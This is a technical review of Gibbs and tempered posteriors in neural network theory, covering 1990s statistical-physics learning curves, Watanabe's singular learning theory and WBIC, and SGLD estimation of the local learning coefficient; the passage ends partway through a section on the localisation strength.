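# Gibbs and tempered posteriors in theories of neural network learning

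## The posterior as a Boltzmann distribution: the physics of learning around 1990

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over the settings of a model, where a setting's probability falls exponentially with its error on the data. An adjustable number, the inverse temperature β, controls how steeply the probability falls. Statistical physicists brought this distribution into the theory of neural networks around 1990 because it has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution of a physical system in contact with a heat bath. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe later used it in a theory of statistical models with redundant parameters, including neural networks. Since 2023, researchers have sampled from it to measure properties of individual trained networks, including language models.

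A neural network computes a function that depends on d adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. Suppose that for an input x the network assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. The usual loss on one example is then −log p(y | x, w): zero if the network gave the correct output probability one, and large if it gave it very little. The training loss L_n(w) is the average over n training examples. Ordinary training looks for a single w with a low loss. A Bayesian treatment keeps every w and attaches a probability to each. It starts from a prior φ(w), a density that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that w assigns to the data. For independent examples that probability is a product of n factors, which equals exp(−nL_n(w)). With a factor β in the exponent, the result is

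p_β(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) dw.

At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. At β = 0 it is the prior, and at very large β almost all the probability is on the weights with the lowest loss.

*Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (Grant, Nestler and colleagues, 2022) sets out the translation into physics term by term. The version below uses this report's notation.

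| Bayesian learning | Statistical physics |
|---|---|
| A weight setting w | A microscopic state of the system |
| Total loss nL_n(w) | Energy of that state |
| β | Inverse temperature, 1/T |
| Prior φ(w) | Weighting of the states before energy counts |
| Z(β) | Partition function |
| −log Z(β) | Free energy, multiplied by β |
| Divergence of posterior from prior | Entropy, with the sign reversed |

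Unlike in a gas, where the energy grows with the number of particles and these are the degrees of freedom, the energy here grows with the number of examples, while the degrees of freedom are the d weights. One can therefore add an example without adding degrees of freedom. At β = 1, going from n to n + 1 examples raises −log Z by exactly the loss of the Bayesian average prediction on the new example, so the free energy also contains information about generalisation.

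In a tempered posterior, L_n is the average negative log-likelihood, as above, and β raises the likelihood to a power. A Gibbs posterior allows any loss, such as the fraction of examples that the network misclassifies. Without a probability model behind the loss, β = 1 has no special status. For some losses, though, choosing the temperature amounts to assuming a noise level. With squared error, for example, exp(−β(y − f(x))²) is a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance 1/(2β).

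### What the free energy yields

Write F(β) = −log Z(β). (Physicists usually divide by β as well.) Differentiating Z under the integral sign brings down a factor −nL_n(w), and dividing by Z turns the integral into an average over the tempered posterior, so

F′(β) = E[nL_n].

The same step works for the average of any function f(w) that does not itself involve β. Both the numerator ∫ f φ exp(−nβL_n) dw and the denominator Z depend on β, and the quotient rule gives

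dE[f]/dβ = −E[f·nL_n] + E[f]·E[nL_n] = −Cov(f, nL_n).

Putting f = nL_n gives F″(β) = −Var[nL_n]. A variance cannot be negative, so the average training loss never rises as β increases.

The middle identity predicts how an average will shift under a small change in temperature, using only fluctuations at the current temperature. Let f be the test loss. If weights with a lower training loss also tend to have a lower test loss, the covariance is positive and cooling lowers the average test loss. Where the covariance is negative, further cooling raises the average test loss, which is overfitting.

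Since the prior integrates to one, F(0) = 0, so F(1), the negative log marginal likelihood that Bayesians use to compare models, equals the area under the curve of E[nL_n] between β = 0 and β = 1. F(β) is also the sum of βE[nL_n] and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the data have narrowed the distribution. p_β is the distribution over weights that minimises this sum. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) uses an optimisation problem of this kind to unify ordinary Bayesian, Gibbs and tempered posteriors.

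The simplest case that one can solve completely is a quadratic loss. Let

L_n(w) = L_min + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ),

with H positive definite and a flat prior. The tempered posterior is then Gaussian, centred on ŵ with covariance (nβH)⁻¹. The integral gives F(β) = nβL_min + (d/2) log β plus a constant, and its derivative is nL_min + d/(2β). Rearranged,

E[nβ(L_n − L_min)] = d/2.

With ten weights and a thousand examples, the average loss is 0.005 above the minimum at β = 1 and 0.05 above it at β = 0.1. This excess does not depend on the curvature H, because a steeper valley keeps the weights closer together by just enough to cancel the effect of the steepness. Physicists call this equipartition, in which each quadratic degree of freedom contributes half a unit of temperature to the average energy. The formula uses the full number of weights, d, which is correct only because moving in any direction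 in weight space raises the loss quadratically. Neural networks are singular models, in which some directions leave the predictions unchanged, so Watanabe's learning coefficient λ replaces d/2.

### A student, a teacher and random examples

Physicists justified studying this distribution by arguing that noisy training can produce it. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) describes the standard method, Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move down the gradient of the total loss while every coordinate receives Gaussian noise of variance 2/β per unit of time. (A non-flat prior adds its own gradient term.) After enough time, the distribution of the weights w settles to the Gibbs form. For weights that take only discrete values, a Metropolis procedure samples from the same distribution. It proposes a change, always accepts one that lowers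 the loss, and accepts one that raises the total loss by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the Gibbs distribution, because its noise comes from the choice of minibatch and differs in strength from one direction to another. SGLD, a minibatch sampler that later work relies on, adds the Gaussian noise deliberately.

In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) assumed this kind of stochastic training and studied the generalisation curve, the average error on new examples as a function of n. A fixed target rule, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a student network is trained to match the labels. The rule is realisable if some setting of the student's parameters reproduces it perfectly. They found that n should generally grow in proportion to d for the error to fall by an amount that does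 not vanish in large networks. The theory therefore takes both to infinity at a fixed ratio, much as physicists study large systems at fixed density.

The difficulty is that the energy function depends on the particular examples in the data set, which stay fixed while the weights fluctuate, much as impurities do in a magnet. Physicists call this quenched disorder. In a large network, log Z per weight is nearly the same for almost every data set, so log Z is the right quantity to average over data sets. The average of Z is much easier to compute, but rare data sets with an exceptionally large Z can dominate it. Physicists average log Z with the replica method, a technique from the theory of disordered magnets. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) call it "powerful, if non-rigorous" in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*.

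Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby also studied two ways to avoid it. The annealed approximation replaces the average of log Z with the log of the average of Z. In the high-temperature limit, β goes to zero and n/d to infinity while βn/d stays fixed, and the annealed approximation becomes exact. To see why, let the loss on an example be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let ε(w) be the probability that student w errs on a fresh input. The average of exp(−β × loss) over one random example is 1 − (1 − e^(−β))ε(w), which for small β is close to exp(−βε(w)). Over n examples, β times the random training loss can therefore be replaced by nβε(w), with a correction that is negligible compared with d. Training error and generalisation error coincide because each example has little influence and there are very many examples. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*,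 describes this "in layman's terms" as learning almost nothing from infinitely many examples.

### A perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

A perceptron outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Let the student's d weights each be +1 or −1, let the teacher's weights v be of the same kind, and let the inputs have independent components with mean zero and variance one. Everything then depends on a single number, the overlap R = w·v/d, which is 1 for a perfect student and 0 for a student that agrees with the teacher on half the weights. Student and teacher disagree on an input when it falls between their two dividing planes, so the error is the angle between the weight vectors as a fraction of a half turn:

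ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

Counting gives the other ingredient. A student with overlap R differs from the teacher in d(1 − R)/2 places, and the number of ways to choose those places is about exp(d·s(R)), with

s(R) = −((1 + R)/2) log((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2) log((1 − R)/2).

The probability that training ends at overlap R is therefore proportional to exp(−d·G(R)), where

G(R) = (βn/d)·arccos(R)/π − s(R).

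For large d, almost all the probability is at the minimum of G. The error term moves this minimum towards R = 1, and the entropy term moves it towards R = 0, where most students are.

At R = 1 both terms are zero, so G = 0 for any number of examples. Elsewhere the derivative of G is zero when βn/d = π√(1 − R²)·artanh(R). The right-hand side rises from zero at R = 0 to a peak of 2.082 at R = 0.83, then falls back to zero at R = 1. When βn/d is below this peak, the equation has two solutions. The smaller R is a local minimum of G, corresponding to a population of poor students, and the larger R is the top of the barrier between that minimum and the perfect student. Solving the equation numerically gives these values.

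| βn/d | Overlap in the poor valley | Error there | G there (perfect student: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| 1.696 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.80 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

At βn/d ≈ 1.70 (Biehl prints 1.69) the perfect student becomes the optimum, and the equilibrium error drops discontinuously from 0.30 to zero. The poor valley remains metastable until βn/d ≈ 2.08, so a network that starts there has to cross a barrier to reach the perfect student, and the barrier's height grows in proportion to d. Biehl warns that such states can considerably delay successful training, and he cites Monte Carlo simulations with hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on whether the number of examples is increasing or decreasing.

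The jump occurs because the posterior gives nearly perfect students negligible probability compared with the perfect one. Flipping one weight of the perfect student turns its weight vector through an angle of about 2/√d, which lowers the exponent by (2/π)(βn/d)√d. The choice of which of the d weights to flip adds back only log d, which is smaller than the decrease when d is large.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, found that the transition to perfect generalisation occurs at all temperatures, not only in the high-temperature limit. Their Monte Carlo runs agreed with the approximate theory quantitatively at high temperature but only qualitatively at low temperature. At zero temperature the student is a random choice among those that fit every example, and the relevant ratio is n/d itself. For that case Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in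 *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, proved that any student consistent with the data is perfect once n/d exceeds 1.448. This is about a sixth above the replica calculation's threshold of 1.245, which agrees with exhaustive computer enumeration for up to 32 weights. General-purpose bounds from learning theory, which hold for any input distribution, are much weaker on this problem and guarantee perfection only when n is of order d^(3/2).

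### Smooth weights, unrealisable rules and the best temperature

If the student's weights are continuous and only their overall length is fixed, the entropy becomes ½ log(1 − R²), which falls to minus infinity at R = 1. Perfect students then occupy no volume, and the network can approach the teacher only gradually. Minimising G gives R = a/√(a² + π²) with a = βn/d, and for large a the error is close to 1/a = d/(nβ). That is twice the excess loss of the quadratic example, because the error here is proportional to the distance from the teacher, not to its square. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, had already reported the inverse dependence on the number of examples for smooth training errors, and the 1992 article extends it to a general inverse power law for smooth networks. The same high-temperature method also works for networks with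 a hidden layer. Oostwal and colleagues used it to show that large networks of sigmoidal units learn to divide the task among their units abruptly, while networks of rectified linear units do so continuously.

Unrealisable rules, which no setting of the student can reproduce, are much harder to analyse. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found that the high-temperature and annealed theories approximate the replica results very well for realisable rules, but generally fail to predict even the shape of the learning curve for unrealisable ones. Unrealisable rules can also produce spin-glass phases, with many equally good minima separated by high barriers, and a network learning such a rule may have a lower generalisation error at a higher temperature. A Bell Labs article, *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), had earlier examined how thermal noise can improve generalisation for a perceptron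 that learns from noisy examples. Grant and colleagues work out a case simple enough to check by hand, a linear map whose training outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². As β increases, the training error keeps falling, but the loss on new examples is lowest at β = 1/(2σ²), where the learner's temperature matches the noise in the data, and rises beyond that because the colder learner fits the noise.

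Thirty years later, experiments favoured temperatures below 1 instead. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 data set and found markedly better predictions at temperatures far below 1. This "cold posterior" effect is a problem for Bayesians because T = 1 should be best if the prior and likelihood are right. (A cold posterior in their sense raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T; a tempered posterior raises only the likelihood.) Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, and found that it vanished without augmentation. But Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian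 neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, still found it after building augmentation into a proper likelihood, and Noci and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, could produce it from data curation, augmentation or the prior alone. A single cause therefore looks unlikely, and solvable models from 2026 support this. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, analyse a generative model in which the best temperature for prediction is above 1 when regularisation or the signal in the data is weak, and below 1, sometimes zero, when they are strong. In a companion calculation, Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles*, find an optimum between 0 and 1 for CIFAR-10 images. Their sampled ResNet-20 ensembles also have an optimum in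 this range on the 1,000 test images least like the training data. Approximate inference adds a further complication. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study a wide linear network with a common Gaussian approximation to its posterior, and prove that no temperature schedule of the power-law form they consider recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact predictions.

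The perceptron curves depend on a formula for ε(w), the error on fresh examples, and deriving it required a known input distribution and a teacher with known weights. Haussler and colleagues list the need to know the input distribution as a disadvantage of their own theory. Someone with a trained image classifier or language model has one finite data set and no teacher to compare the model with, so they can't write down a counterpart to arccos(R)/π or s(R). The identities for F′, F″ and the response to β hold for any fixed data set, without a known input distribution or teacher, and a sampler can estimate the averages in them.

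## Degenerate models and the temperature 1/log n: Watanabe's theory and WBIC

The physicists of around 1990 let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since 1999, instead fixes the number of weights d and lets the number of examples n grow. The examples can come from any fixed distribution, known or unknown, that meets some technical conditions. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) presents the theory to physicists as statistical mechanics with a random Hamiltonian, meaning an energy that depends on the data.

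Let L(w) be the expected loss on a new example, let w₀ be a minimiser of L, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss. As n grows, the training loss L_n approaches L, and the posterior concentrates where K is close to zero. The free energy then depends on the shape of K around its minimum.

### When the best weights are not a single point

If w₀ is a single point and K rises quadratically in every direction from it, the model is regular and the earlier quadratic example applies. Written out with its constant terms, the free energy at β = 1 is

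F(1) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ),

where ŵ has the lowest training loss and H is the matrix of curvatures there. Only the first two terms grow with n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, keeps those two and drops the rest. Statisticians compute it for several models and prefer the one with the lowest value.

If a network with two weights computes f(x) = abx and the true outputs are noise around zero, then K = a²b² up to a constant factor. K is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best weights form a cross. The curvature of K is zero along each arm, and in every direction at the centre, so det H = 0 everywhere on the cross. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, and the formula fails. More data would not help, because no Gaussian has a cross-shaped set of most probable points. The same problem affects most models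 with hidden layers or hidden variables, including neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models.

### Volume in place of curvature

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < ε. For small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, the region K < ε is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For the cross, with a and b uniform between −1 and 1, the region is |ab| < √ε and its probability is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, this probability is 0.056. For the regular excess loss a² + b², it is 0.00008, about 700 times smaller.

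The free energy follows from this volume. At β = 1 the factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it, so Z is roughly exp(−nL_n(w₀)) times V(1/n). The random difference between L_n and L changes log Z only by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the result as

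F(1) = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where the remainder R_n converges in distribution. For the cross with a thousand examples, the terms in λ and m add up to 1.5, whereas BIC adds 6.9.

The proof uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem, which guarantees coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and the prior volume element becomes a positive function times |u₁|^(h₁)···|u_d|^(h_d). Each coordinate with k_j > 0 gives a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it in any one coordinate patch. The cross already has this form, with two ratios of ½. For Watanabe's example of a three-weight neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, the new coordinates give λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2. Finding such coordinates requires separate algebra for each model and true distribution,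 and is still a research topic even for small models, as in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026).

With a single weight, one can see directly what λ does to the average loss. Let the loss be w^(2k) and the prior flat. Substituting w = (nβ)^(−1/(2k))·u into the partition function gives

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβw^(2k)) dw = (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) × a constant,

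so F(β) = (1/(2k)) log β plus a constant. Its derivative is the average of nw^(2k), and multiplying by β gives

E[nβw^(2k)] = 1/(2k).

This result is exact at every temperature. The value is 1/2 for a parabola, as equipartition requires, and 1/4 for a quartic. It also equals λ, because the region where w^(2k) < ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/(2k)). With n = 1,000 and β = 1, the weight is typically about 0.03 from the minimum of the parabola and about 0.18 from the minimum of the quartic, yet the average loss in the quartic is half as large.

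### One temperature in place of an integral

One cannot apply the free-energy law directly to real data, because λ and m depend on the unknown distribution of the examples. One can compute F(1) by sampling, as the area under the curve of E[nL_n], but this takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate run at each of many temperatures.

Watanabe reduces this to one run. The interval from β = 0 to β = 1 has length one, so the area under the curve equals its average height. Unless every weight setting has the same training loss, the curve keeps falling as β rises, so it equals its average height at exactly one point β* between 0 and 1. At β*, E[nL_n] = F(1).

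To locate β*, one needs the height of the curve. For β of order 1/log n, Watanabe proves that

E[nL_n] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + smaller terms.

The free-energy law gives F(1) = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms. The two agree when 1/β = log n. The unknown λ cancels, so β* approaches 1/log n whatever the learning coefficient is. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion is the average at that temperature:

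WBIC = E[nL_n] at β = 1/log n.

The logarithm comes from the range of temperatures at which the data influence the posterior. The excess λ/β persists down to β of about 1/n, below which the prior dominates, and the area under λ/β from 1/n to 1 is λ log n. In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) describe β* geometrically as the value of β at which the tempered posterior has the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior as from the ordinary posterior.

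Averages at two temperatures also give an estimate of λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown nL_n(w₀), which leaves

λ ≈ (E₁[nL_n] − E₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂),

where E₁ and E₂ are the averages at β₁ and β₂, both constant multiples of 1/log n.

### The test on reduced-rank regression

Watanabe tried both formulas on reduced-rank regression, for which algebraists had already found λ. This two-layer network without a non-linearity models an output as BAx plus noise, where A compresses the input x to H numbers and B expands these to the size of the output. With six inputs and six outputs, it has 12H weights, and many pairs A, B have the same product BA.

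The true matrix had rank 3. Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 500 examples, so β = 1/log 500 ≈ 0.16, and used a Metropolis sampler to draw 2,000 weight settings from the tempered posterior for each model. He estimated λ using β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n, reweighting the samples drawn at β₁ instead of running the sampler again at β₂.

| Rank H | Half the number of weights | λ in theory | Average estimate of λ | Average WBIC, relative to rank 3 |
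|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 17,828.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 3,017.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 16.6 |

WBIC was lowest at rank 3 in all 100 data sets. At the higher ranks, the estimates of λ were slightly low and their standard deviation grew, reaching 0.88 at rank 6. Watanabe attributes the low estimates to the terms that grow more slowly than log n.

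At rank 6, λ is 17, whereas a regular model with 72 weights would have λ = 36. Most of the difference comes from redundancy, since only the 36 entries of the product BA affect predictions, and a regular model with 36 parameters would have λ = 18. The remaining drop from 18 to 17 comes from the factorised form, which puts extra prior volume near products of low rank.

Each additional rank adds 6 log 500 ≈ 37 to BIC before any improvement in fit, which is several times the differences in WBIC between ranks 3 and 6. Watanabe notes that a smaller penalty permits larger models, which helps prediction when no finite model is exactly right but makes it harder to identify a true model among the candidates. In an example from *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026), two causal graphs are almost equivalent at a singular setting of the parameters, where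 BIC favours the sparser graph and WBIC leaves them nearly tied.

### Errors at realistic sample sizes

At β = 1/log n, one of the smaller terms in E[nL_n] is random and equals U_n·√(λ log n/2). U_n has mean zero and is approximately Gaussian for large n, with a variance below one if some weight setting reproduces the true distribution. With λ = 10 and n = 500, the main term λ log n is 62, and the standard deviation of the random term can be as large as 5.6. The ratio of this standard deviation to the main term shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so halving the ratio requires raising n to the fourth power, from 500 to about 60 billion.

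In some models this term vanishes. Around a parabolic minimum, sampling noise adds a term proportional to w to the loss, and its effects on the two sides of the minimum cancel. Around a quartic minimum, the noise term is proportional to w², which has the same sign on both sides, so the effects do not cancel. Reduced-rank regression always has the cancelling symmetry, so the experiment above did not test WBIC where its error is largest.

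The theorems also need a condition called relatively finite variance. Let f(x, w) = log p(x | w₀) − log p(x | w), whose average over x is K(w). The condition is that, near the minimum, the average of f² is at most a constant times the average of f. This keeps sampling noise from hiding small differences in expected loss. The condition holds if the model is regular or if some weight setting reproduces the true distribution. Watanabe warns that it can fail otherwise. A neural network trained on photographs or text is singular, and its weights are unlikely to reproduce the true distribution exactly, so for such a network the condition is an assumption that needs checking.

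Friel and colleagues examined how well 1/log n approximates β* in samples of ordinary size. They found that WBIC tended to underestimate the free energy, and so overstate the evidence for a model, especially with few examples and a weak prior. Making a flat prior ten times wider in each direction divides its density at w₀ by 10^d and raises F(1) by d log 10. But if the data have already narrowed the distribution at β = 1/log n, the average loss there hardly changes, so WBIC stays almost the same.

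One of their examples, in which the free energy can be computed exactly, compares two regression models for the strength of 42 specimens of pine. For the first model, β* was about 0.19, while 1/log 42 is 0.27. WBIC underestimated both free energies, giving 308.34 and 299.84 when the exact values were 310.13 and 301.70. The two errors nearly cancelled in the comparison, so the estimated odds in favour of the second model were 4,469 to one on average, against an exact value of 4,554. With a more informative prior, worth about one observation, WBIC was too high, and the estimated odds were 4.5 instead of 10. With the same kind of prior on medical records of 532 women, WBIC agreed with several slower methods to two decimal places. With a weak prior on those records, it was too low by about six units.

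Part of the underestimate comes from the singular fluctuation ν rather than the prior. In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) showed that the expected value of WBIC is lower than the free-energy law's two leading terms by ν(β) at β = 1/log n. He calls this overestimation because he works with the log evidence, −F(1), which is too high when the free energy is too low. For large n, ν(β) is the expected value of β/2 times the sum of n variances, one for each training example, where each is the variance of log p(x_i | w) over the tempered posterior. WBIC falls short because weights drawn from the tempered posterior partly fit the noise in the training data, which lowers their training loss. Adding an estimate of ν raised WBIC for the first pine model from 308.09 to 310.10, almost the exact value. For the second, it raised WBIC from 299.33 to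 300.83, still 0.87 too low. The correction does not contain the prior density, so it can't remove the error that a weak prior causes.

### Estimating λ from fluctuations

The two-temperature formula requires a choice of gap between the temperatures. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019), the gap shrinks to zero. Differentiating nL_n(w₀) + λ/β gives −λ/β², and the derivative of E[nL_n] is −Var[nL_n], so

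λ ≈ β²·Var[nL_n] at β = 1/log n.

Imai fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to data from a single Gaussian. The model has three parameters and λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimates of λ averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000 examples. The standard deviation was about 0.14 in both cases.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, found this estimator fragile because it relies on a variance, which squares the effect of any stray sample. In one run on a model with λ = 1.25, it gave 4.07. They propose (WBIC − nT_n)/log n instead, where T_n is the training loss of the Bayesian average prediction at β = 1. The new estimator gave 1.59 in the same run. On a mixture of two Poisson distributions with λ = 0.75 and 750 examples, both estimators averaged between 0.75 and 0.76, but the new one had a quarter of the variance. It requires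 a second set of samples, drawn at β = 1.

Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, try to avoid that second set for another of Watanabe's criteria, WAIC, which estimates the loss on new examples and normally requires sampling at β = 1. They prove that, on average and for large n,

n·WAIC = WBIC − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n).

Samples at β = 1/log n are enough to estimate every term on the right-hand side of the equation. But their bound on the error from estimating λ grows like √(log n), while model complexity contributes only λ to n·WAIC, so for now the equation is more useful as theory than as a way to save computation.

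### The second derivative as a heat capacity

In physics, a system's heat capacity is the energy it absorbs per degree of warming, and it equals β² times the variance of the energy. Imai's estimator is therefore a heat capacity at β = 1/log n. In the one-weight example, the heat capacity is exactly 1/(2k) at every temperature, so a quartic valley absorbs half as much energy per degree as a parabolic one.

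Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, extends the analogy to ν and claims that ν at β = 1 is exactly half the variance of the total loss. This is wrong because it treats the sum of the n individual variances as the variance of the sum, which also includes the covariances between examples. A Gaussian with unit variance and an unknown mean is a counterexample. At β = 1, with a flat prior, the individual variances add up to about 1, so ν = 1/2, but the variance of the total loss is 1/2, so Plummer's claim would give ν = 1/4. The covariances matter because raising the mean makes the examples above it more likely and those below it less likely. Imai had already quoted the correct relation from Watanabe's earlier work, in which the variance of the total loss at β = 1 tends to λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative of ν. Plummer's experiments estimate the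 sum of the individual variances, so they give information about ν but not about the heat capacity.

A companion article, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026), is better supported. It starts from the covariance identity derived earlier and considers only quantities determined by the model's predictions, such as the singular values of BA but not the entries of A or B. For each such quantity f, Plummer tracks the average and the susceptibility, β·Var(f), as the temperature changes. One experiment measures how many of a small network's ten hidden units contribute to the output. That number falls as β rises, and the susceptibility peaks at temperatures where settings with different numbers of active units coexist. The susceptibility peaks similarly in a mixture model and a reduced-rank regression.

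Plummer compares these peaks to phase transitions, but a peak alone is weak evidence for one. In a regular model with a single weight, a Gaussian prior of variance v centred on zero, and the loss w²/2, the susceptibility of w² is 2β/(1/v + nβ)². This peaks at β = 1/(nv), although the posterior stays Gaussian and only narrows as β grows. To distinguish a transition from this kind of crossover, one would have to check whether the peak sharpens as the model or the data set grows, as the jump in the perceptron does. Plummer describes the experiments as illustrative and notes that sampling over a wide range of temperatures can require a lot of computation for large models.

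## Measuring one trained network: the local learning coefficient, 2023 to 2025

The learning coefficient λ is a property of a whole model, meaning all the weight settings that a given network architecture allows. For large n, the free energy depends on the lowest-loss region with the smallest exponent, wherever it lies in weight space, so λ may describe a different setting from w*, the one where training ends.

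Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, give an example with two weights, where the excess loss is

K = (a − 1)²(a² + b²)⁴.

K is zero along the line a = 1 and at the isolated point a = b = 0. Near the line, K rises quadratically in one direction, so the volume with K < ε is proportional to ε^(1/2). Near the isolated point, K is close to the eighth power of the distance r, so the region K < ε is roughly a disc of radius ε^(1/8), with an area proportional to ε^(1/4). The whole model therefore has λ = 1/4, but a network that training has brought to the line has a local coefficient of 1/2. Counting the directions that leave the loss unchanged would also be misleading, because the line has one such direction and the isolated point has none, yet for small ε the point has more low-loss volume around it.

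The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*), is the same volume exponent computed inside a small ball around w*, with the loss measured relative to L(w*). The definition requires that w* has the lowest expected loss in the ball and that no equally good point in the ball has a smaller exponent. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best weight settings. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret the LLC as an amount of information. Halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume of weights with loss within ε of L(w*) by about 2^λ(w*), so specifying such weights takes about λ(w*) more bits.

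### From a ball to a sampler

Lau, Murfet and Wei proposed a way to estimate the LLC of a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, later published an expanded version with tests on more architectures. The derivation starts by restricting the free-energy integral to the ball. Watanabe's free-energy law then gives

F(ball) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n + smaller terms.

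With 50,000 examples, log n is 10.8, so an LLC lower by 10 offsets a training loss higher by only 0.002. A lower LLC can therefore make one region more probable than another only if their losses are almost the same.

A ball has a hard edge, which is awkward for a sampler that follows gradients. The next step replaces it with a Gaussian factor centred on w*, so that the sampled distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

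The localisation strength γ controls how strongly the Gaussian pulls samples back towards w*. Applying WBIC to this distribution approximates F(ball) by the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n leaves the estimate

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

SGLD supplies the samples. Starting at w*, it repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

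where η is the step size, L_batch is the loss on a random minibatch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight. The error from using a minibatch has a variance proportional to η², so with small enough steps the deliberate noise dominates it.

For a data set of 50,000 images, nβ = 50,000/10.82 ≈ 4,621. If the loss is 0.10 at w* and averages 0.12 over the samples, the estimated LLC is 4,621 × 0.02 ≈ 92. An error of 0.001 in the average loss would change the estimate by 4.6. A regular model with a million weights would have a coefficient of 500,000, so its average loss would have to be 108 higher than its loss at w*. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

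Lau, Murfet and Wei tried the method on a network with 1,863,690 weights, trained on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits. The estimates were around 1,000. They were lower after training with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find regions of low local free energy, than after ordinary SGD. For each optimiser, the estimates varied little across 80 runs.

### How the settings change the estimate

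A quadratic valley shows what γ does. Suppose that the loss rises as ½hu² with distance u from w* in some direction. Without the Gaussian pull, this direction contributes ½ to the estimate, by equipartition. With the pull, the variance of u falls from 1/(nβh) to 1/(nβh + γ), and the contribution becomes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

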